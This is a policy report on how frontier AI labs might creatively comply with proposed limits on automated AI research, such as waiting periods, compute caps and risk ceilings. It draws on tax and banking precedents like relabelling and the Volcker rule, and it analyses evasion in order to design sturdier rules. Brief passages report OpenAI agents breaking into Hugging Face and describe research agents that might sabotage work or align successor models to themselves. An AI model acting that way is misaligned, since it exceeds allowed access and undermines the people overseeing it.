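# How frontier AI labs could comply creatively with limits on automated AI research

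## What creative compliance is, and what automated AI research is

Creative compliance is the practice of satisfying the words of a rule while defeating its purpose. The term comes from research on tax and company accounts, where the practice is old and well documented. Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. During 2026 it became a large part of the work at the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Several groups have proposed limits on it, such as a cap on the computing power a lab may use to improve its models, or a delay before a lab may use a new model for AI research.

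A lab could break a limit on automated AI research outright, or it could comply with the limit's exact wording and carry on much as before. The second is harder to detect and much harder to punish. Most of these limits are still proposals, so the evidence about how a lab might get round them comes largely from finance, where firms have spent decades avoiding similarly structured rules.

### Four responses to a rule

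The concept of creative compliance comes from the sociologist of law Doreen McBarnet, whose paper *When compliance is not the solution but the problem* (2001) draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators in Britain and Australia. McBarnet observes that some people pay a tax bill willingly (committed compliance), some complain but pay (capitulative compliance), and some invent expenses or carry cash abroad in a suitcase (non-compliance). People with enough money can also comply creatively, by having lawyers rework the legal form of what they do until they can claim that it falls outside a costly rule or inside a favourable one.

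If a regulator capped the computing power that a lab may use for capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI models more capable, the lab might respond in any of these four ways. A committed lab would move its machines to other work. A reluctant lab would do the same but lobby against the cap. A lab in breach would run the extra experiments and falsify its reports to the regulator. A creative lab would also run the extra experiments, but accurately report them under a description that the cap does not cover.

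The law itself creates some of the opportunity for creative compliance, because legislators bargain, draft imperfectly and cannot foresee everything. But McBarnet argues that the law alone does not produce it. Someone also has to regard the law as "a material to be worked on" and then work on it. She says such people look for gaps, matters a rule does not mention, which support the argument "where does it say I can't do that?" They also look for exemptions and exclusions, and restructure an activity to fit inside one. Finally, they look for precise definitions and thresholds, because a firm that knows exactly where a line is can design its activity to fall on the side it prefers.

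Precision is on that list because McBarnet found that creative compliance does particularly well under tight rules, where a good adviser can work out from the wording exactly what will count as compliance. Regulators tend to write tighter rules because they worry about uncertain law, but doing so can make creative compliance easier.

Her shortest example is British national insurance, a contribution that employers and employees both pay on wages. Financial firms began to pay part of their salaries as large bonuses in shares. Nobody owed contributions on shares, but employees could sell them for cash at once. Legislators then extended the charge to any payment in a "traded commodity on a recognised exchange". The firms switched to fine wine, which also had a clear price and could be sold for cash immediately, but wasn't traded on a recognised exchange.

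Firms did not have to lie at any point in that sequence. Each time, the employee ended up with money and the arrangement satisfied the wording of the rule in force. The new rule also made the next step easier to plan, because once the test was trading on an exchange, firms knew to pay in something that was not traded on one.

People can exploit gaps in rules in much the same way. When the British government proposed charging value added tax on domestic fuel, some institutions, including university residences, sold their boilers to a separate company but left them in the basement. The company bought the fuel, reclaimed the tax as any commercial business could, and sold the institution hot water, which was not taxed.

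### Why it is attractive, and what its defenders have right

A firm that complies creatively can always say that it acted lawfully, and often nobody contests the claim. Only a court can settle whether the claim is true, and the regulator's penalties are of no use until it does. McBarnet describes this as a change in the regulator's problem from enforcement to enforceability, because penalties are for people who break rules, and the firm has a barrister's written opinion that it has broken none.

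Losing also costs a firm little. A scheme that fails in court is treated as a tax plan that did not work, and it seldom carries the stigma of fraud. McBarnet has elsewhere called this "fraud insurance". Suppose a scheme would save £1 million and the advisers charge £50,000. If a firm that loses pays only the £1 million that was due all along, the scheme is worth trying at any chance of success above one in twenty. If losing also brings a £5 million penalty, the chance has to be better than about five in six. So a rational firm will try quite bad arguments, as long as the law treats them as honest.

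The line between creative compliance and breach blurs in practice. McBarnet quotes the Australian Commissioner of Taxation on arrangements that had begun "edging to the fraudulent". The distinction still matters for AI labs because detection is a remedy for breach, such as lying to an auditor about what a lab's machines did, but not for a lab that describes its machines truthfully in categories chosen to its advantage.

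There are serious arguments for letting people rely on the letter of a rule. Legislators write exemptions so that people will use them, and someone who puts savings into a tax-free account is doing what the legislators intended. People also need to know what a rule requires before they act. When British courts began to judge tax schemes by their substance rather than their form, a joint committee of solicitors' and accountants' professional bodies objected that the new approach was uncertain and retrospective, gave officials too much power, and opened the way to arbitrary decisions. Australia's Ralph Report, a 1999 review of business taxation, called on the government to state that its anti-avoidance rule would not apply to the ordinary and straightforward use of the law's structural features. Even an enforcer, the chairman of the British panel that polices company accounts, was reluctant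 to override something "which Parliament, rightly or wrongly, wrote in".

McBarnet accepts that uncertainty is a real concern, but she replies that governments turn to broad principles because firms have abused the specific rules, so the firms that complain of vagueness helped cause it. That seems right about the wine scheme, but it is less persuasive for a taxpayer who never used such a scheme and still has to live with the vague rule.

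Both parts of the argument apply to AI. If a cap exempts safety research (work meant to make AI systems safer) and a lab responds by doing more of it, the exemption has worked, and it would be silly to call the lab evasive. Its engineers can also fairly expect to know, before they start an experiment, whether it counts against the cap. The defence no longer applies when the lab changes only how it describes the work.

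### How AI systems help to build AI systems

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop that the Georgetown research centre held in July 2025, uses "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development. That definition is broad enough to include an engineer's autocomplete. In a narrower sense, automated AI research means that the AI system does the work itself. The system is usually an agent, which is a model that can read and edit files, run programs, and use the results to decide what to do next, over many steps and without a person typing each instruction.

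Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work roughly into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research. OpenAI's September 2026 report *Research acceleration* uses six finer phases borrowed from the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing the idea, building the code and datasets, running the training and the tests, analysing the results, and communicating them.

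A researcher who suspects that a change to the training recipe will produce a better model can ask an agent to test it. The agent writes the code and launches small training runs to compare results with and without the change. Other agents may prepare data, for example by writing practice problems and checking the answers. If the change helps, the team adds it to the main training run, which uses many chips for a long time. Agents watch that run for faults, diagnose them and sometimes repair them. The run produces a new model, which powers the next set of agents. If each generation of AI systems improves the one after it, the result is recursive self-improvement.

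Agents still do some of these tasks more than others. In January 2026, OpenAI's researchers used them mostly to write research and infrastructure code. By August, every category of use had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Some OpenAI teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them.

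### How far it had gone by late 2026

AI labs automated coding first. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. That figure is a poor guide to who is doing the research, since a person may have decided what every line was for.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how much of their research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the labs use their computing power. Claude, Anthropic's model, "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) puts the February figure at under 1%. Leading a task means completing most of it from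 a broad request while a person supervises, corrects the model and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues add that over 90% of the work was at the level "AI collaborates" or higher, and that a person can supervise and approve in this sense without understanding what the model did. Anthropic's index weights tasks by the human working time they represent and relies partly on ratings that Claude itself produced.

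OpenAI measures how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers delegate to them. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's report on the company's November account. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers changed what they delegated over those months, so some of the gain may come from better choices of task. Success also varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 79% success rate on those checks but a 75% failure rate on complex coding for inference, the running of trained models.

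Anthropic's 26% is a share of all its research and development work, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate within a selection that staff made, so the difference between the two numbers isn't meaningful. A regulator who based a limit on one number would be restricting something quite different from a regulator who used the other.

It is less certain how much all this speeds up AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly specified tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*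 (2026) relied on most heavily. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August. METR's estimate deserves more weight for Anthropic because it is later and rests on inside access, but it covers only one company and the kind of task where progress is easiest to measure.

### Why a lab might comply creatively, and why it might not

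McBarnet expects creative compliance wherever the people under a rule have a motive to resist it and the money or know-how to do so legally. Frontier labs have the money and the know-how, and their most obvious motive is competition. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has argued that if one lab paused alone, it would only change who leads. A lab that believes this will probably also believe that reading a cap strictly while its rivals read it loosely would only change who leads.

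The other motive, which may be stronger, is to keep chips in use. A lab has already paid for its chips, or has signed contracts to pay for them, so a limit on one use frees them for another. OpenAI has published an example. On August 7, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company confined Astra to higher-security research environments. Over the following week, the processors allotted to Astra-class work fell by 59.2%, while the allotment to other classes of model rose by 17.2%, making up about 85% of the loss. (These percentages imply that the other classes had been using about three times as much as Astra-class work, so the total across the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%.) OpenAI concludes that under new controls, computing power will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses".

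The restriction covered one model and researchers were free to work on the rest, so no one was evading it. But the episode shows how quickly people find other uses for idle chips even when nobody is trying to defeat a rule, and it is evidence from inside an AI lab of the pressure that a cap would have to withstand. The idea that a lab would choose the other use because it serves the restricted purpose under another name is an inference from finance.

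But there is a good deal of evidence that people in the labs want limits to work. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP reads the letter as claiming that the labs are close to fully automating AI research and development, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace the work is a good response. IFP judges that the first claim has empirical support and that the other two rest more on qualitative argument. The signatories asked for the means to slow down, which is a weaker commitment than asking for a slowdown.

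Senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief science officer responded to a later proposal of Pachocki's by publishing data of a kind that labs rarely share; Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". OpenAI has also accepted a delay that no law required. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company then paused reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

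A lab can sincerely call for a slowdown while speeding up its own work. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that on September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, in the middle of the period in which METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. This need not be hypocrisy, since someone can want a limit on everybody and still decline to slow down first.

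The employees also matter because creative compliance takes labour. Somebody has to find the exemption, redraw the category and write the memo, and much of that work would fall to researchers and engineers, some of whom signed the letter. They could refuse to do it or tell outsiders about it. The letter's request for an international effort also partly addresses the competitive motive, since a limit that binds every lab removes the complaint that restraint hands the lead to someone else. But it doesn't address the incentive to use idle chips, and a lab has the most to gain from finding a way round the limit when all its rivals are keeping to it.

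## The limits proposed for automated AI research

Regulators can't measure recursive self-improvement directly, so any limit on it has to apply to something else that an inspector can check. The proposals of 2026 differ in what they restrict: the age of the model that does the research, the share of a lab's chips used for the research, the traits of the finished system, the subject of the research, or an assessor's estimate of the danger. A company that complied creatively would try to change whichever of these the rule restricted.

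*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) sorts the ideas into three broader groups: input limits (fewer resources for AI development), safety gates (standards that a developer must meet before going on) and speed limits (only so much progress at a time). Leicht would combine all three in sequence, and expects politicians to choose a blunt limit, such as shutting down a lab or two, if no clever design is ready. Most of the detailed designs date from the second half of 2026, and several of the people who wrote them call them rough.

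### Waiting periods

A waiting period stops a lab from using a new model for capabilities research until a set time after the model's training ends. The lab's older models continue that research in the meantime, and customers may get the new model before the lab's own researchers do.

The best-known proposed limit comes from Anthropic's chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, sets out five principles for a federal law, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei points out that labs have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, he imagines models that build their own successors without human intervention or understanding, which he thinks may soon be possible and would be dangerous. The law needs to draw a line somewhere between the two.

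Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reprints a passage proposing a waiting period before any company could use "a frontier AI model with significantly greater capabilities" to "enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". The wait would last "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and an agency could lengthen it substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of its own. The company promises not to apply any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" for 14 days after training it, as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security work during those days, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). *Anthropic's next model slips to January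 as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei calls the wait an experiment that may grow longer.

The proposed law and Anthropic's voluntary promise differ in scope as well as length. The law would restrict the new model's work based on its effect, since it forbids using the model to enhance future ones, while the promise restricts research based on its aim. A safety project that happened to make the next model more capable could therefore break the law, read strictly, but would be allowed under the promise. But the promise covers every model that advances the frontier, while the law would cover only models that are "significantly" more capable, and somebody would have to decide what that means.

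*How to pace the US frontier* proposes the longest wait before a model can conduct AI research or assist with it, with a best guess of nine months. AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published the proposal about a week after the lab employees' letter in July. The group would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. An auditor would have to review what a model had been doing and decide whether it counted as AI research, which the group thinks is achievable with some practice.

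A related rule limits models by capability instead of age. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, writing as elifland and romeo (2026), call an age rule a lag and a capability rule a freeze. Under a freeze, a lab may not use any model above a fixed capability level for AI research, however old the model is. To score models, they suggest something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single measure of how capable a model is.

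A long wait slows research most if AI systems can improve each other quickly, because a nine-month-old model would then be far behind the newest one. This makes the rule easier to accept politically, since people who doubt that AI will improve so quickly would expect to lose little by agreeing to it. A long wait also postpones the time when a lab's research agents are capable enough to sabotage the research or to align the next model to themselves.

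### How much delay a wait would buy

Lifland ran the shorter waits through the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A wait of 60 to 90 days delays full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout, the same milestones would come about two weeks and four weeks later, respectively. These medians are highly uncertain. Lifland assumes that the 60 to 90 days begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement in a model, which he acknowledges is generous. Amodei's wording would exempt small improvements.

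Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated similar delays to the arrival of superintelligence, of 126 days from a 60-day wait and 37 days from a 14-day wait. They used the same model, the AI Futures Project's latest, so the agreement checks the arithmetic but hardly tests the assumptions.

Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. A single 60-day wait therefore costs a lab less than 60 days of progress. But the wait starts again with each new model, so the total delay comes to more than twice the length of one wait. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, made a cruder calculation. If disaster is six model generations away and research stops completely during each wait, six 14-day waits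 add up to 84 days of delay. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half of that, though the two calculations do not end at quite the same point.

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would not provide that much time. Amodei makes a more modest case for the short wait. He argues that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting at once on the next generation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Lifland welcomes the 14-day wait partly as practice in using the technique, and wants the statutory wait to exceed 90 days.

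In the same essay, Anthropic announced that it had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland models this delay quite differently, with a median estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks that is slightly too low. The lab's other research continues while pretraining is on hold, so a six-week delay can slow progress very little.

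### Compute caps

A compute cap limits how much of a lab's computing power goes to capabilities research, whichever models do the work. Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project published the most detailed design, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, in November 2026. It pairs the cap with verified compute disclosure, in which a company regularly reports what its chips did and an outside auditor checks the report. Without the report, rivals would have to trust a lab's claim that it was keeping to the cap.

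The company first logs every job its chips run in a database, with the hours of chip time, the type of chip and the time window. For a research job, the entry lists the owner and links to the code and datasets. It also links to any jobs or agents that the job started and to the agent, if any, that started it, so an auditor can trace a chain of automated work back to its beginning. For inference, the entry records the account that made the request, the model used, the amount of text and whether the output feeds into training. It also includes the transcript, unless the company has agreed not to keep the customer's data.

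The company then converts the hours on different chips into H100-equivalents and uses AI classifiers and people to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even when it also makes models safer. Their main examples are experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and the internal inference that supports any of these. So the chips that run a lab's coding agents count against the cap, as do those that run the experiments. The company also estimates how much of its computing power sat idle because machines were spare or broken, or because new racks were not yet in use.

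Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot precisely define capabilities work. They think the exact wording matters little as long as a lab cannot get large capability gains from chips it has classified as doing something else. This condition is hard to meet because the cap applies only to chips that the lab has classified as doing capabilities work.

The company then publishes a report, perhaps every two weeks, which an outside auditor verifies. The report gives the overall allocation, the method behind it, the conversion ratios between chips, and an estimate of the error, including any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company classed as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

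Dean and Larsen do not think this basic procedure is good enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to try to defeat it. They argue that with additional measures, an auditor could hold the error to about 6% even during a slowdown. If that means 6 percentage points of a lab's total computing power, the error would equal two-fifths of a 15% cap.

Their website illustrates the idea with an invented company before and after it moves computing power away from capabilities research:

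| Use of computing power | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output feeds into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The capabilities total is the sum of the top two rows, 66% before and 20% after. If a lab trains on what its models write for customers, those customers' requests help improve its next model, so that share counts toward the total too.

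Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a tighter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. (An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement fast enough to carry AI systems' abilities far beyond ours.) Larsen and Dean do not think a year is enough, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

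A year is a lot more than a 60- to 90-day wait buys in the same group's modelling, although the forecasts use different milestones. There is a simple reason to expect a cap to have a large effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress depends on research labour and research compute:

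speed ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If a lab's research compute fell from 66% of its chips to 15% and its labour stayed the same, its research would slow to about 51% of its former speed. The true fall would be larger, because the agents that supply much of the labour run on chips that count towards the cap. If labour shrank in the same proportion as compute, speed would fall to about 23% of what it was.

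Tadepalli also argues for caps on the grounds that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration in Anthropic's research, compared with the 80% that METR attributed to it. The lower estimate allows for a company's strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments when its researchers become more productive. If this estimate is right, a good part of the acceleration comes from computing power, which a cap can restrict directly.

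The economist Li Gan reaches a result less favourable to caps in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Gan models a lab that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. A regulator limits how much service customers can lose and how long any capability can be delayed. The lab can take extra computing power for safety research from either of the other two uses. Taking it from customers early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one version of the model and from 25% to 14% in another. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research.

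This points in nearly the opposite direction from Dean and Larsen's example, where the customers' share more than doubles. The proposals have different aims: Dean and Larsen want more time, while Gan's customer-funded rule leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Gan's result also depends on more computing power for safety research producing more safety knowledge, which is far from certain when nobody yet knows what that knowledge would consist of. I would not give up a cap because of this result, but it is a fair warning that a policy can achieve a slowdown or more safety research without achieving the other.

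The AI Futures Project's July proposal set floors instead of a cap. A lab would spend at least 70% of its computing power on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. To avoid arguments over what counts as safety research, the lab would have to publish the code and results of all work done with the safety share, with limited exceptions. A lab that used that share to improve its models would therefore pay the full cost but share the benefit with every competitor. The safety floor would start at around 5%, low enough to do little harm even if the lab spent all of it on capabilities.

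Lifland and Dean think caps are about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better, and would ideally have both. A cap slows research as soon as it takes effect, while a waiting period has more effect later, when new models are much better researchers than old ones.

### Bans in a bill and a draft treaty

A ban applies a yes-or-no test instead of setting a permitted amount. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published in the magazine Reason in November, objects that the bill covers systems already in use. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as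 a priority for the next Congress. Under a bill like this, a company would have no quota to manage, so it would focus on whether its system has a listed trait. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would only have such systems monitored, so it sets no limit for a company to get around.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted an international agreement that goes further. Larsen and Dean want to gain time for durable arrangements such as this one. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training, measured in computing operations, and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The research ban depends on the subject of the research, so it would apply to both people and AI agents, however much computing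 power they used.

### Limits based on risk

In his fifth principle, Amodei wants the government to block models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*). The principle sets no fixed number for these thresholds. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked for much the same in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

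The AI Futures Project worked out how a regulator might quantify the danger. Several outside assessors, each with an employee's level of access, would estimate the risk that a company's operations pose over a coming period. The regulator would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require the result to stay below a ceiling, such as a 1% existential risk per month. The figure comes from an example in which a full-speed race carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover and careful regulation reduces it to about 40%. Three companies at 1% each create a combined risk of roughly 3% a month, which accumulates to 40% in about 17 months. The group acknowledges that this is an enormous risk to permit. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

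People who favour a slowdown disagree about whether limits like these are better than caps. A constant cap causes most of its delay early, while models are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project would prefer the delay to come later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help more with safety research. A risk limit also rewards precautions other than delay. If a lab caught a model trying to align its successor to itself, it should withdraw that model, but a cap gives it no particular reason to. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has likewise argued for blocking the internal use of risky models rather than reallocating computing power.

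One objection is that the assessors would have to be accurate about something that has never happened, while companies pressed them to find that their models were safe. Another is that a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a percentage that applies to everyone. In July the AI Futures Project called the risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal system, but said it needed more preparation. By December Lifland was listing the choice between caps and Amodei's thresholds among the group's disagreements with Amodei, citing the group's recent post arguing that safety-based pacing is the wrong method for now.

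The case for caps looks stronger for now. The AI Futures Project gives an existing METR risk report as a model for the assessors, but that report contains no numerical estimates of risk. A risk ceiling of 1% a month would therefore depend on a kind of measurement that the assessors have not yet demonstrated. McBarnet's work on precise rules is a reason to doubt caps, since a lab can plan around a capped percentage more easily than around a judgement. But if the lab misstates the percentage, there are logs that could prove it.

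### What is in force

None of these proposals was binding law in early December 2026. Amodei's waiting period is a request to Congress, the Sanders-Casar bill has not passed, and MIRI's agreement is a draft. No binding limit has come to light in any country, though it is difficult to rule one out. In mid-November, Leicht wrote that no one knew what pacing would mean in practice.

Anthropic has committed to its 14-day wait, but it wrote the commitment itself and can change it. Anthropic and OpenAI have also delayed their next flagship models, but those decisions set no rule for later models.

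Disclosure could give a voluntary commitment some legal force. Dean and Larsen suggest that labs first put their compute reports in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. Later the reports could move into financial filings, where a false statement carries real liability. A lab that had announced its own cap would then have a legal reason to describe its compute truthfully, even if no statute imposed a cap.

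### The example lab

This report uses a hypothetical lab with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents to compare ways around these limits. The lab is subject to a 15% compute cap and a 90-day waiting period, which is the upper end of Amodei's range. Safety research is exempt from both limits.

Before the limits, the lab divided its chips as Dean and Larsen's unpaced company does, with 660,000 H100-equivalents on capabilities research. The cap allows 150,000, so it has to find other work for 510,000. If it follows their paced example and gives the extra five points to customers, it ends up with the following allocation:

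| Use | H100-equivalents under the cap |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 150,000 |
| Serving customers | 560,000 |
| Safeguard classifiers | 110,000 |
| Safety and other non-capabilities research | 110,000 |
| Idle | 70,000 |

In each two-week reporting period, the lab's chips supply 336 million H100-equivalent hours, of which capabilities research may use 50.4 million. Because the cap is a share of total hours, the lab could run twice as much capabilities research and still comply if it doubled its chips.

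Suppose the lab finishes training a new frontier model on March 1. Its safety researchers can use the model immediately, but its capabilities researchers must keep using the previous one until May 30. If the lab finds a way around the waiting period, it gains the number of days before May 30 that it starts using the new model to help build its successor.

The gain from a way around the cap can be measured by how many H100-equivalents beyond the 150,000 it lets a lab use to make models more capable. Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of how much those chips would speed up software progress. If the lab used another 150,000 with the same research labour, progress would be about 1.37 times as fast as under the cap. If its labour also doubled, because the extra chips ran more agents too, progress would be twice as fast as under the cap.

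## Relabelling restricted work as permitted work

A lab that relabels its research carries on as before but reports it in a different category. Any firm can do this if a rule restricts one activity but permits a similar one, and the firm's own staff decide which of the two they are doing.

Under a compute cap, regulators can detect and count chips, and cloud providers can see whether a job is training or inference. Gan points out that it is harder to tell safety research from capabilities research. The hardware doesn't reveal which kind of research it is being used for. Gan quotes an Anthropic filing that calls the company's computing power "a single, fungible pool", which it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use.

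No law has yet required a lab to keep to such a cap, so the expectation that a lab would relabel its chips is inferred from other industries. A good measurement of relabelling comes from Chinese corporate tax.

### Office costs reported as research

The Chinese government offered a large tax cut to firms that spent more than a set share of their sales on research and development. The required share depended on the firm's sales. Economists call such a threshold a notch because the tax bill drops all at once when a firm crosses it.

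A hypothetical firm has sales of 100 million yuan and profits of 10 million, and its tax would fall by 1 million if it spent at least 4% of sales on research. It spends 3 million, so it is 1 million short. Hiring more engineers to close the gap would cost about as much as the tax cut saves. The firm could instead reclassify 1 million of office salaries as research spending and keep the whole tax cut without changing what any of its staff do.

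Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, measured how much firms relabelled other expenses as research. They used the firms' tax records and a 2008 corporate tax reform to separate the effect of the tax incentive from what the firms would have done anyway. Reported research rose significantly, and relabelling accounted for part of the rise. An earlier summary under the same title (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) mentions relabelled administrative spending in particular. The 2021 paper fits an economic model of the firms' choices to the data and estimates that relabelled expenses made up 24.2% of all the research that firms reported.

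So about three-quarters of the reported research was real, and the same model implies that doubling real research would raise a firm's productivity by 9%. Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato, one of the economists, told the Duke Chronicle that firms were "gaming the system a little bit" (*Chinese companies leverage 'research and development' for tax cuts, study finds*, 2018). That seems fair, since the policy did much of what the government wanted but cost more than it should have.

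A minimum share for safety research, such as the 25% that the AI Futures Project suggested in July, would be quite similar to the Chinese threshold. The idea predates the 2026 proposals. Gan recalls that in 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had then secured to aligning superintelligence, and that a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A lab could meet a minimum more easily by labelling more of its work as safety, or stay under a cap by labelling less of it as capabilities.

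The 24.2% figure can't be applied directly to AI. A lab's relabelling should be easier to defend, because a capabilities experiment may look just like a safety experiment, while a tax inspector can often see that a payroll clerk is not a researcher. But computing jobs also leave detailed logs, and an auditor with access to them would have more evidence than a tax inspector with a ledger.

### The same trade, for a different reason

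The Volcker rule, which Congress passed in July 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, bans American banks from proprietary trading, meaning short-term trading for their own profit. It also limits their investments in hedge funds and private equity. The rule's explicit aim is to reduce risk-taking, according to the slides *Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions* (Chung, Korte and colleagues, 2015). Banks may still make markets, which means holding a stock of securities so that clients can buy or sell at once. They may also hedge, by taking a position that offsets a risk they already have.

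Suppose a bank buys $100 million of corporate bonds. If its clients are likely to want those bonds next week, it is making a market. If the bank stands to lose money elsewhere when the bonds rise in price, it is hedging. If it buys them only because a trader thinks the price will rise, the purchase breaks the rule. The bank buys the same bonds from the same seller in each case, so an examiner can't tell from the purchase alone whether it was lawful.

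The regulators who wrote the detailed rule in 2013 therefore tried to infer purpose from things they could observe. They presumed a position was proprietary if the bank held it for less than 60 days, unless the bank could show otherwise. A market-making desk had to keep its inventory within the "reasonably expected near term demand" of its clients, and a hedge had to relate to specific, identifiable risks. Banks with large trading operations also had to report measurements such as how quickly their inventory turned over.

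These tests rely heavily on the bank's own judgement. If a desk expects clients to want $60 million of bonds and buys $100 million, it has to explain the extra $40 million. If it forecasts demand of $100 million, it has nothing to explain, and an examiner would have to dispute the forecast.

The economists Jussi Keppo and Josef Korte studied how banks responded to the announcement of the rule. *Full compliance?* uses ten years of quarterly data on every bank holding company in the United States. Keppo and Korte treated a bank as affected if it had traditionally held a large trading book or large investments of the kinds the rule would restrict. *Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions* reports that affected banks cut their trading books, relative to total assets, by 2.34% more than other banks did. But the affected banks' overall risk did not fall, because they made their remaining assets riskier.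 The paper also found some evidence that they took more risk in trading and hedged their ordinary banking business less.

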